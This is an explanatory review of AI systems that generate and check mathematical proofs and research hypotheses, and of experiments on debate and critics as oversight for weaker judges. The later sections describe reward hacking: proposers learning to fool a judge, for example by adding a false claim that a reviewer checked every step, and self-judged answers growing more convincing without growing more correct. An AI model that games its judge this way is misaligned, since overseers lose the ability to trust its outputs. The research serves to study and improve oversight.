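| New, at least in part | 4 |

Two of the four new results solved a whole problem, and the other two solved one part of a problem. The team's experts thought none would make a research paper on its own, though mathematicians later worked with Google's models to extend one, about whether certain rapidly converging sums must be irrational, into a paper. The other nine problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found the published solution to five of them and worked out its own for four, including one nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. The team had counted nine new results before its final literature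 search, and still counted five in January 2026.

In most of the 50 proofs that were correct but missed the point, Aletheia had misinterpreted terms whose definitions it had not been given. Suppose a problem asks whether a set of positive whole numbers is "complete", meaning that every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct members. A solver who reads this as "every number" can answer no whenever the set lacks 1, since smaller members can't add up to it. The proof is valid but answers a much easier question. Feng and colleagues spent more time on the intended meaning and the literature than on any other part of the work.

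A verifier that is good at judging single proofs could still have accepted the 137 flawed ones. Suppose it wrongly accepts only 5% of flawed proofs, and the generator makes twenty independent attempts at a problem it can't solve. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Repeated attempts raise the chance of finding a correct proof, but they also raise the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one, and on very hard problems nearly all the attempts are wrong.

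On easier problems, a larger share of the surviving answers were correct. With a newer Gemini model, Aletheia answered 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems and earned 96% of the marks on those 29. It answered fewer than 60% of the doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct.

First Proof is a series of tests that uses research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of Aletheia on the first ten problems in February 2026. Both versions produced proofs for the same six problems, and a majority of the experts consulted accepted nine of the twelve proofs. The headline result was six out of six because the team could put forward the better of the two proofs for each problem, a choice it based partly on its own expertise.

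It is hard to say how much of this success came from the loop. Gemini Deep Think, an agent without Aletheia's separate verifier, solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems while using about twice as much computing power. But the comparison favours Aletheia, since the 13 problems were chosen because Aletheia had solved them. Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed.

### Checking the critic's objections

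A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and object to a correct proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a second critic, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the flaws the verifier cites exist and whether they justify its grade. The idea is that checking an objection is easier than finding one. In training, the verifier's score for matching an expert's grade is multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for its reasons, so a correct grade gets no reward if its reasons score zero.

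The resulting rise in the verifier's quality score, from 0.85 to 0.96, is limited evidence of improvement because the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured the score. Better evidence comes from later work, in which the team used the two critics to grade new proofs automatically. Several verifiers read each proof, and an objection counted only if most of the meta-verifiers' assessments confirmed it. In spot checks, these grades agreed well with experts' judgements.

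DeepSeekMath-V2 also learns to criticise its own proofs. Proof quality makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the model's self-assessment makes up the rest. A model that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. Without this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

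For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then pairs the best proofs with criticisms of them, writes improved versions and repeats the process for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. If each check had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, that proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. The stopping rule therefore works only if wrong rejections are rare or the system can produce many correct proofs.

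Experts then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and when the system failed, it could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof. On competition problems, passing all the checks was therefore a good sign that a proof was right. However, all 64 checks came from one model, so they would have missed any error that the model can't detect.

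Newer models still struggle to reject a bad proof for the right reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a benchmark from July 2026, the best model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so for 55.8% of invalid proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* also found that scoring only the verdict makes models look much better at checking proofs than they are.

A stricter critic catches more errors but may raise more false alarms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a critic that checks proofs step by step. In a small test, it found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs but approved only eight of the eleven valid ones. One of its objections was correct on a literal reading of the problem, but experts in that field take the missing condition for granted.

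### Newer systems and outside referees

The second round of First Proof, in June 2026, was a more independent test. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves, removed the systems' names from the proofs and gave each proof to at least two expert referees. They counted a proof as a success if it needed at most minor revisions.

The best of the four systems, ProofCouncil, solved six of the ten problems. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes and revises the proof while another criticises it (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, *ProofCouncil*, 2026). The critic normally remembers earlier drafts, but a fresh copy replaces it every three rounds. If a critic that remembers earlier drafts accepts a proof, a fresh critic must accept it too.

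On one problem, the critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted the proof seven times. A fresh critic rejected it each time, and the referees later agreed that it was incomplete. The two critics were copies of the same model, so they presumably shared many blind spots, but only the first had read the whole history of the argument. This fits the suggestion by Aletheia's developers that a long chain of reasoning can make a false conclusion look better supported.

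ProofCouncil's critic still wrongly accepted one proof, which rested on a technical claim that the cited papers did not support. It also rejected, at every stage, a proof that the referees considered correct. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, AI proofs often explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. A critic that looks for mistakes in what is written may miss such gaps.

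Schmitt and colleagues also found that ProofCouncil often kept patching one difficulty without getting closer to a complete proof. It still did better than its underlying model alone. With one attempt per problem, the model solved four of the nine problems for which ProofCouncil returned a proof. But the model's attempt cost about $12 per problem, compared with $350 for ProofCouncil.

Schmitt and colleagues also collected 30 open problems from researchers, who have reviewed 21 of the answers. The researchers judged five to be complete solutions and two more to be promising, and another eight made useful progress. None of the 21 contained a false proof of the problem as stated, in sharp contrast to Aletheia's results seven months earlier, though the problems and underlying models were different. Two of the answers solved easier versions of the problem. Schmitt and colleagues point out that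 more rounds are unlikely to reveal a misreading, because the critic reads the problem in the same way as the author. Misreadings are therefore part of the critic's blind spot in the survival model.

The scores rose again in the third round, in October 2026. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A system built on Claude Opus 5.5 submitted answers to only five, and three were correct. The problems differed from those in the second round, so the rise from six to nine doesn't measure how much ProofCouncil improved.

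Systems that work through hundreds of problems still depend on people to confirm the results. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a run on 420 open problems from papers at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The run produced 41 promising answers, and the original papers' authors have confirmed four. The other 37 may also be correct, since the team reported only results that it had checked carefully and that those authors had verified.

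### Co-Scientist and its tournament

Biological hypotheses are harder to check, because a convincing argument for a drug doesn't show that it works. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system of several agents that run on Gemini. A scientist first states a research goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat leukaemia. The system then works in a cycle:

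1. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
2. A reflection agent criticises them. It can search the web, which helps it to reject ideas that sound new but are implausible.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs by simulating a scientific debate, and picks a winner.
4. An evolution agent improves the hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.

The winners gain points under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Beating a stronger opponent gains more points than beating a weaker one. In the chess version, a player rated A should score on average 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) against an opponent rated B, so a player with a 200-point lead should average 76%.

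An Elo rating measures only how often the judge prefers a hypothesis to its rivals, so one hypothesis would come top even if every hypothesis in the tournament were false. Gottweis and colleagues found that, on average over 203 research goals, ratings kept rising as their system spent more time on a problem. The increase shows that the ranking agent preferred the later hypotheses, but the researchers acknowledge that the ratings come from the system itself and not from independent ground truth.

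The human ratings offer only weak support. For 11 research goals, experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5.

### Did the tournament predict laboratory success?

Researchers tested some of the hypotheses in the laboratory. For leukaemia, they treated cancer cells with the suggested drugs. For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, they used small liver-like structures grown from human cells.

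| Hypotheses | Tested | Showed the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, first group | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence for the disease | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |

Six successes out of eleven is encouraging, but some are modest. The one effective drug in the second group, KIRA6, worked on one type of leukaemia cell at about an eighteenth of the dose needed to affect non-cancerous cells. Two of the other three types required a higher dose than the non-cancerous cells did. Gottweis and colleagues describe the cell tests as an early check that can't replace animal studies and clinical trials.

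These results can't show whether a higher Elo rating makes success more likely, because nobody tested low-rated hypotheses. Nobody tested randomly chosen drugs either, so how many of those would also have slowed the growth of leukaemia cells is unknown. The evaluation of POPPER, by contrast, included hypotheses that its developers had deliberately made false. Experts also chose which of Co-Scientist's suggestions to test. In the first group, oncologists picked five drugs from the 30 that the system ranked highest, so the oncologists may deserve some of the credit.

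A fair test would take hypotheses from the top and bottom of the ranking and have laboratory staff test them without knowing which were which. It would also need to be much larger. If 55% of the top-rated hypotheses and 30% of the low-rated ones worked, the test would need nearly 60 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cell tests are probably cheap enough to make that feasible.

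Another of Co-Scientist's results is closer to a test against a known answer. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist the question with little background. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA spreads by using the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria. This was a single case, and repeating the exercise with many unpublished findings would show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

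### What did the filtering?

In the Erdős run, Aletheia's verifier, itself a model, filtered out answers to 488 problems before mathematicians read them, though it may have rejected some correct proofs. The mathematicians then rejected all but 13 of the 200 answers they could grade. In Co-Scientist's first leukaemia test, the tournament produced a list of 30 drugs, which oncologists cut to five and laboratory experiments cut to three. Only the experiments could show whether a drug affected the cells, but they were limited to the five drugs the oncologists had kept from the tournament's list.

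A proof checker can do much of the mathematicians' work. In 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, along with formal proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reviewed the outside assessments of these results that August and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results. It adds that people had not independently reconstructed every informal proof.

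Mismatches between formal statements and the original problems remain a risk, much like the misreadings that led to Aletheia's 50 correct but irrelevant proofs. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that one large collection of formal conjectures has needed 511 corrections for such mismatches, for 3,604 statements.

Model critics can help with this. For that dataset, researchers translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mismatches. The models found mistakes in the translations for 11 papers, which the researchers confirmed and corrected. For seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem itself was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

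## Does a critic help a weaker judge reach the truth?

Mathematicians and laboratory tests did much of the filtering in those research systems. Often no such check is available, and the judge knows less than the proposer. Researchers have measured whether a critic makes a weaker judge more accurate, using models they asked to argue but did not train to do so. The critic raised some judges' scores by about 15 points and did not help others. The result depends mainly on what the judge can see, how much better the critic is than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, what the researchers compare debate with, and whether the judge is a person or a model.

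### What the experiments compare

The researchers know the right answers and hide them from the judge, so they can count how often its verdicts are right. The simplest comparison is with the judge's verdicts when it hears no argument.

Some researchers assign each debater an answer, and others use the proposer-critic version of debate. Researchers also either assign the consultant an answer or let the consultant choose one.

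Debate has a much higher baseline to beat when the consultant chooses its own answer than when researchers assign one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the stronger model correctly answered 84% of the questions that came without a source text. A judge who believed everything this model said would be right 84% of the time if the model chose its own answers, but only 50% if the researchers assigned them.

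### Quoting a text that the judge can't see

The early experiments used questions about long stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish's team had people write debates of one or two turns. Kenton and colleagues report that these debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues recruited members of New York University's debating team and let the debaters, but not the judge, read a science-fiction story. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argued for an assigned answer. When GPT-4 argued in place of the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

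A year later, stronger models did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used the same kind of story and a tool that verified quotations.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Quotations make the judge's task much easier. Suppose two debaters disagree about why a pilot abandoned her ship. One says she ran out of fuel, and the other quotes a line in which she checks the tanks and finds them full. The judge needs no special skill to see who is right. But a judge does even better with the whole story. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model judge that could read it scored about 92%. Much of the benefit of these debates therefore came from giving the judge evidence that the researchers had withheld.

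Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding questions in mathematics, science and logic on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy with assigned answers, but its advantage over the judge alone nearly disappeared. Of the two judges moderately weaker than the debaters, GPT-3.5 improved with debate, but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not improve significantly. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without the debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged debates between copies of itself.

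In their experiment, when a consultant chose its own answer, judges tended to accept it whether it was right or wrong. When another model argued against that answer, judges caught many more wrong answers but also rejected some more right ones.

### When the critic knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tried to predict when a critic will help a judge who can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new grid. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic, another instance of the same model, decided whether to agree with it. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic.

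The main measure, *macro-F1*, is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect", which prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. Each F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of those verdicts that are right and R is the share of the solutions deserving that verdict that received it. If 61% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is right 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.38 because its F1 for "incorrect" is zero.

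| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Solved alone, proposer / judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
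| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two results are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

The judge improved mostly by rejecting more incorrect solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions it accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. A critic can name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then trace the program on that input. On the programming problems, a second consultant didn't help the judge as much as the critic did, so the benefit there didn't come simply from more argument.

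Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better at classifying solutions than a judge who has read only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge alone, and judges who heard the critic came within three points of its score. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in those two pairings also did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, as the last column shows for correct verdicts.

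Whether debate helps depends on how the critic compares with the judge, not on whether the critic is better at checking than at solving. Checking was easier than solving in every pairing, including the two in which debate failed, so it can't explain why the results differed.

A formula shows how the two conditions are related. Let c be the critic's accuracy, w the chance that the judge overrules the critic when it is right, and d the chance that the judge overrules it when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

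c(1 − w) + (1 − c)d

A judge who copies the critic never overrules it, so w and d are both zero and the judge's accuracy is c. Copying still helps if the critic is more accurate than the judge. Checking the critic improves on copying only if the judge catches enough of the critic's errors to make up for the sound objections it overrules. Suppose the critic is right 80% of the time, and the judge catches half of the critic's errors but overrules it in a tenth of the cases where it is right. The judge's accuracy is then 0.72 + 0.10, or 82%, only two points better than copying.

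The successful judges may have copied the critic more than the checking rates suggest. A June follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong about the hardest problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judges' success was "rubber stamping", although the prompt told the judges to verify the solution themselves.

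Copying the critic is fairly safe when the critic's goal is a correct verdict, as it was here, but a judge who copied a critic with the opposite goal would be badly misled. In a comment on the follow-up, one reader objected that using a critic whose goal is a correct verdict makes the protocol an aid to grading rather than a test of adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version isn't adversarial.

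The experiment also covered only five pairings. Both conditions held in the three successes and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Every judge came from the same company as its critic, so they may have shared blind spots.

### One objection is usually enough

Elasky and colleagues then removed the speeches that followed the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, and its score did not change significantly. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that cutting debates from three turns to one made no significant difference. For a designer who only needs a verdict, a single independent critique takes less compute than a full debate and apparently works about as well.

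Replies may matter more in other settings. Kenton and colleagues found in their 2026 training game that an extra reply from the proposer helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard one. The format may also limit what replies can achieve. Debaters in most of these experiments could argue however they liked, whereas in the prime-counting example of Irving and colleagues, each turn must narrow the dispute. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the weaknesses of the looser format.

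### The baseline can create the gain

The June follow-up added three pairings on mathematics problems. It also gives scores for judges who read only the solution, without a defence or a critic, which allows a stricter comparison.

| Task | Proposer / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
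| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In mathematics, all three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution, and transcripts showed that the defense led them to accept wrong answers. The gpt-oss judge scored 6 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but no higher than with the solution alone, so the critic only undid the harm caused by the proposer's speeches. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate gained 15.5 points over consultancy but only about 5 over the solution alone. Debate beat both alternatives by a wide margin on the puzzles, and on code with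 the larger Qwen pairing, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain those gains.

The same reader also pointed out that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who give both verdicts about equally often, even if they are guessing. When half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves a random 50% of them scores 0.50, while one who approves a random 90% scores about 0.40. Debate makes judges less inclined to approve, so it could raise their scores without making them better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

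Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code. Random guessing at the judge's observed approval rates would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference that accounts for only about 1 of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three pairings that had succeeded in May. In the two that had failed, it rose by about one point or less, which could be chance. The objection therefore reduces the size of the effect but doesn't account for all of it.

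### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues compared humans and weaker AI models as judges of the same material. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For example, the true statement about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s was that it restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it only supported exploratory research.

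Each judge chose a statement and gave a confidence score, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the main debate condition, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. With a consultant who argued for an assigned statement, accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

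The result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The percentages are consistent with about 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy condition. With groups that small, chance could easily produce the 9-point difference in final accuracy. The debate group also started well below the 50% that guessing would give. If some of its members guessed both times, their average would have moved towards 50% even if they learned nothing from the debate.

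The table shows how the models did when they received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Apart from the human result, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The study's title refers to improvement, not accuracy, and every model in the table except Gemma was still far more accurate than the people. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. A judge that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 percentage points, but it can lose many more if a skilled debater persuades it to change correct answers.

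To put the models in a position more like the human judges', Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. This lowered the five larger models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, but made no significant difference for the other three. These results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to a false belief after a good argument may just be following its instructions rather than failing to be persuaded.

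Khan and colleagues' results also count against a general difference in how much debate helps human and model judges. Debate raised the accuracy of both by 28 points on questions about stories the judges could not read. The debaters could give both kinds of judge the evidence they needed in a form that was easy to check.

People were right more often when they were more confident. Across the debate conditions that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61% of people's verdicts after reading a debate were right, compared with 74% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A system could act on the confident verdicts and send the others for further checking, although only 28% of verdicts would meet a threshold of 85.

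### Panels of judges

Several judges can outperform one if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges into panels and counted the votes. The panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result in the study. Discussing the question with other judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

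Panels of models did not significantly benefit from voting, and seven judges were no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss their answers and reach a consensus, the accuracy of the group's decision fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to adopt the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. Even when they were free to disagree, copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. A lone copy with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a lone copy with a wrong one.

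Panels of different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. The prompts for the mixed panels also included varied, invented personal backgrounds, so the better results may not be due entirely to using different models.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studied why copies of one model add so little. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decided whether a claim followed from a piece of evidence. One copy played a sceptic, one an advocate for the claim and one an expert in the field. They could change their answers after reading each other's arguments. A fixed set of rules, based mainly on majority vote, then produced the verdict, without a separate judge to weigh the arguments.

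On six benchmarks, the panel ranged from 8.5 points more accurate than a single judge to 4.4 points less accurate. The single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so these figures don't measure the effect of debate. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge, the panel's 8.5-point lead became a 1.3-point deficit.

Ji found that the panel's second-round arguments were nearly always close in meaning to those in the first round. The errors of the advocate and the expert had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that they always went wrong together. Ji also tried seven rewritten sets of instructions for the three roles, but the panel misjudged 49 of 120 test claims under the original version and all seven alternatives. Giving copies of a model different roles therefore did little to remove the errors they shared. Ji suggests using different models or giving the agents different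 evidence.

### Letting the debaters agree

Debaters with fixed sides can't concede, even when one sees that the other is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let debaters change their answers. Two strong models first answered difficult multiple-choice questions independently, and the researchers kept the 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one was right. The models then looked for the *crux*, the premise or step behind their disagreement, and at each turn either could adopt the other's answer. They stopped when they agreed, or after five turns. A weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

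The table gives the average accuracy of two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the third row, the judge read arguments that the two models wrote independently.

| What the judge relied on | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| A debate with fixed sides | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| A cooperative exchange | 56.5% | 67.6% |

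Over all conditions, cooperation averaged 62.1% and debate 49.2%. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would give 50%, so the debates did not help these judges choose between them. This fits Elasky and colleagues' account, in which a critic's superior knowledge helps only if the judge can use it. Jiang and colleagues also found that cooperation lost its advantage with stronger judges, who did slightly better with debate on the questions used for that comparison.

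The case for cooperation is weaker than it looks from the averages. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, two separate arguments worked better than the cooperative exchange. In each pair, one model was also right much more often than the other. Always accepting the better model's answer would have been right about 65% of the time, slightly more often than cooperation, though a weak judge would first have to know which model was better.

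Cooperation also leaves the judge few disagreements to settle. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. When one model talked the other out of the right answer, the judge almost never noticed. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". They assume that both models are honestly trying to find the answer, and acknowledge that dishonest models would defeat both their method and debate.

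## What happens when proposer and critic are trained against each other?

The debaters in those experiments didn't learn from winning or losing. When a model does learn from a judge's verdicts, it repeats whatever earned a good one, whether that was a correct answer or a trick. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, training a proposer against a critic gave more accurate answers than training the proposer alone, and the accuracy lasted. But the critics learned tricks too, and the method worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques.

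### Learning from a judge's verdict

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt at a task. If the task has an answer key, a program can set the reward. Otherwise another model can act as judge, which is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

Every judge makes some mistakes, and a proposer trained against it tends to learn to exploit them. Suppose a judge approves 80% of correct solutions and 30% of ordinary wrong ones, but 95% of wrong ones that end with a note claiming that a reviewer has checked every step. At first the proposer hardly ever writes such a note, so training mostly favours correct solutions. Once the note has appeared a few times by chance, training makes it more common, because wrong solutions with the note are approved more often than correct solutions. The reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. This is *reward hacking*, called judge hacking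 when the reward is a judge's verdict. According to *RLAC* (2025), judge hacking often happens when a judge has to weigh many criteria at once, because the best weighting varies from prompt to prompt.

### A proposer with no critic

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without a key. Training favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward, acceptance didn't rise more than accuracy, which rose by about three points. The problem therefore came from using the model's own verdicts as the reward, not from the training method.

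The wrong answers also became more convincing to models not used in the training. A Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even a panel that required all three judges to accept an answer let through 55% of the wrong ones. Training directly against such a panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and also made a larger model outside the panel easier to fool.

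A short formula shows when this can happen. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, u the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and v the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)u − av

Since u can't be more than 1, the gap can't be more than 1 − a. For a proposer that is right 20% of the time, the maximum gap is 80 points, and training produced one of about 74. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When it could reason, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was only about 9 points. The result suggests a risk of hacking on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, but hacking isn't certain even there. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as proposer, hacking occurred in three of five runs.

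### Early debate training

A critic should make such tricks less rewarding, because it is rewarded for exposing them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first encouraging evidence in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small Llama model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was right 4 percentage points more often after this training. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

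Training also led the debaters to quote nearly twice as much text from the story, while the consultants came to quote less and repeat themselves. The debaters' skill carried over almost perfectly to a second judge, but the consultants' carried over much less well, so some of what they learned probably worked only on the judge used to train them.

Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether training improves a model's own answers.

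### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with the training game from the first section, in which the proposer earns r, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic earns 1 − r. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and the judge could solve about 67% of them on its own. The proposer solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

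The judge received the proposer's written solution and the critique, but not either player's private reasoning. For comparison, the team trained a lone proposer whose solutions went to the judge without a critique, and another whose reward came from the answer key. The table gives the highest accuracy each reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
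| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers gives a rough ceiling for what a judge could achieve. It scored 77.30 points, compared with 74.74 for debate and 72.63 for the lone proposer. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the lone proposer and the ceiling (2.11 of 4.67 points).

The two-point gain is modest, and the 45% is less certain than it looks because the ceiling comes from a single training run. There were three runs of the lone proposer and four of debate. The team calculated a 99.9% chance that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this overstates the probability because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

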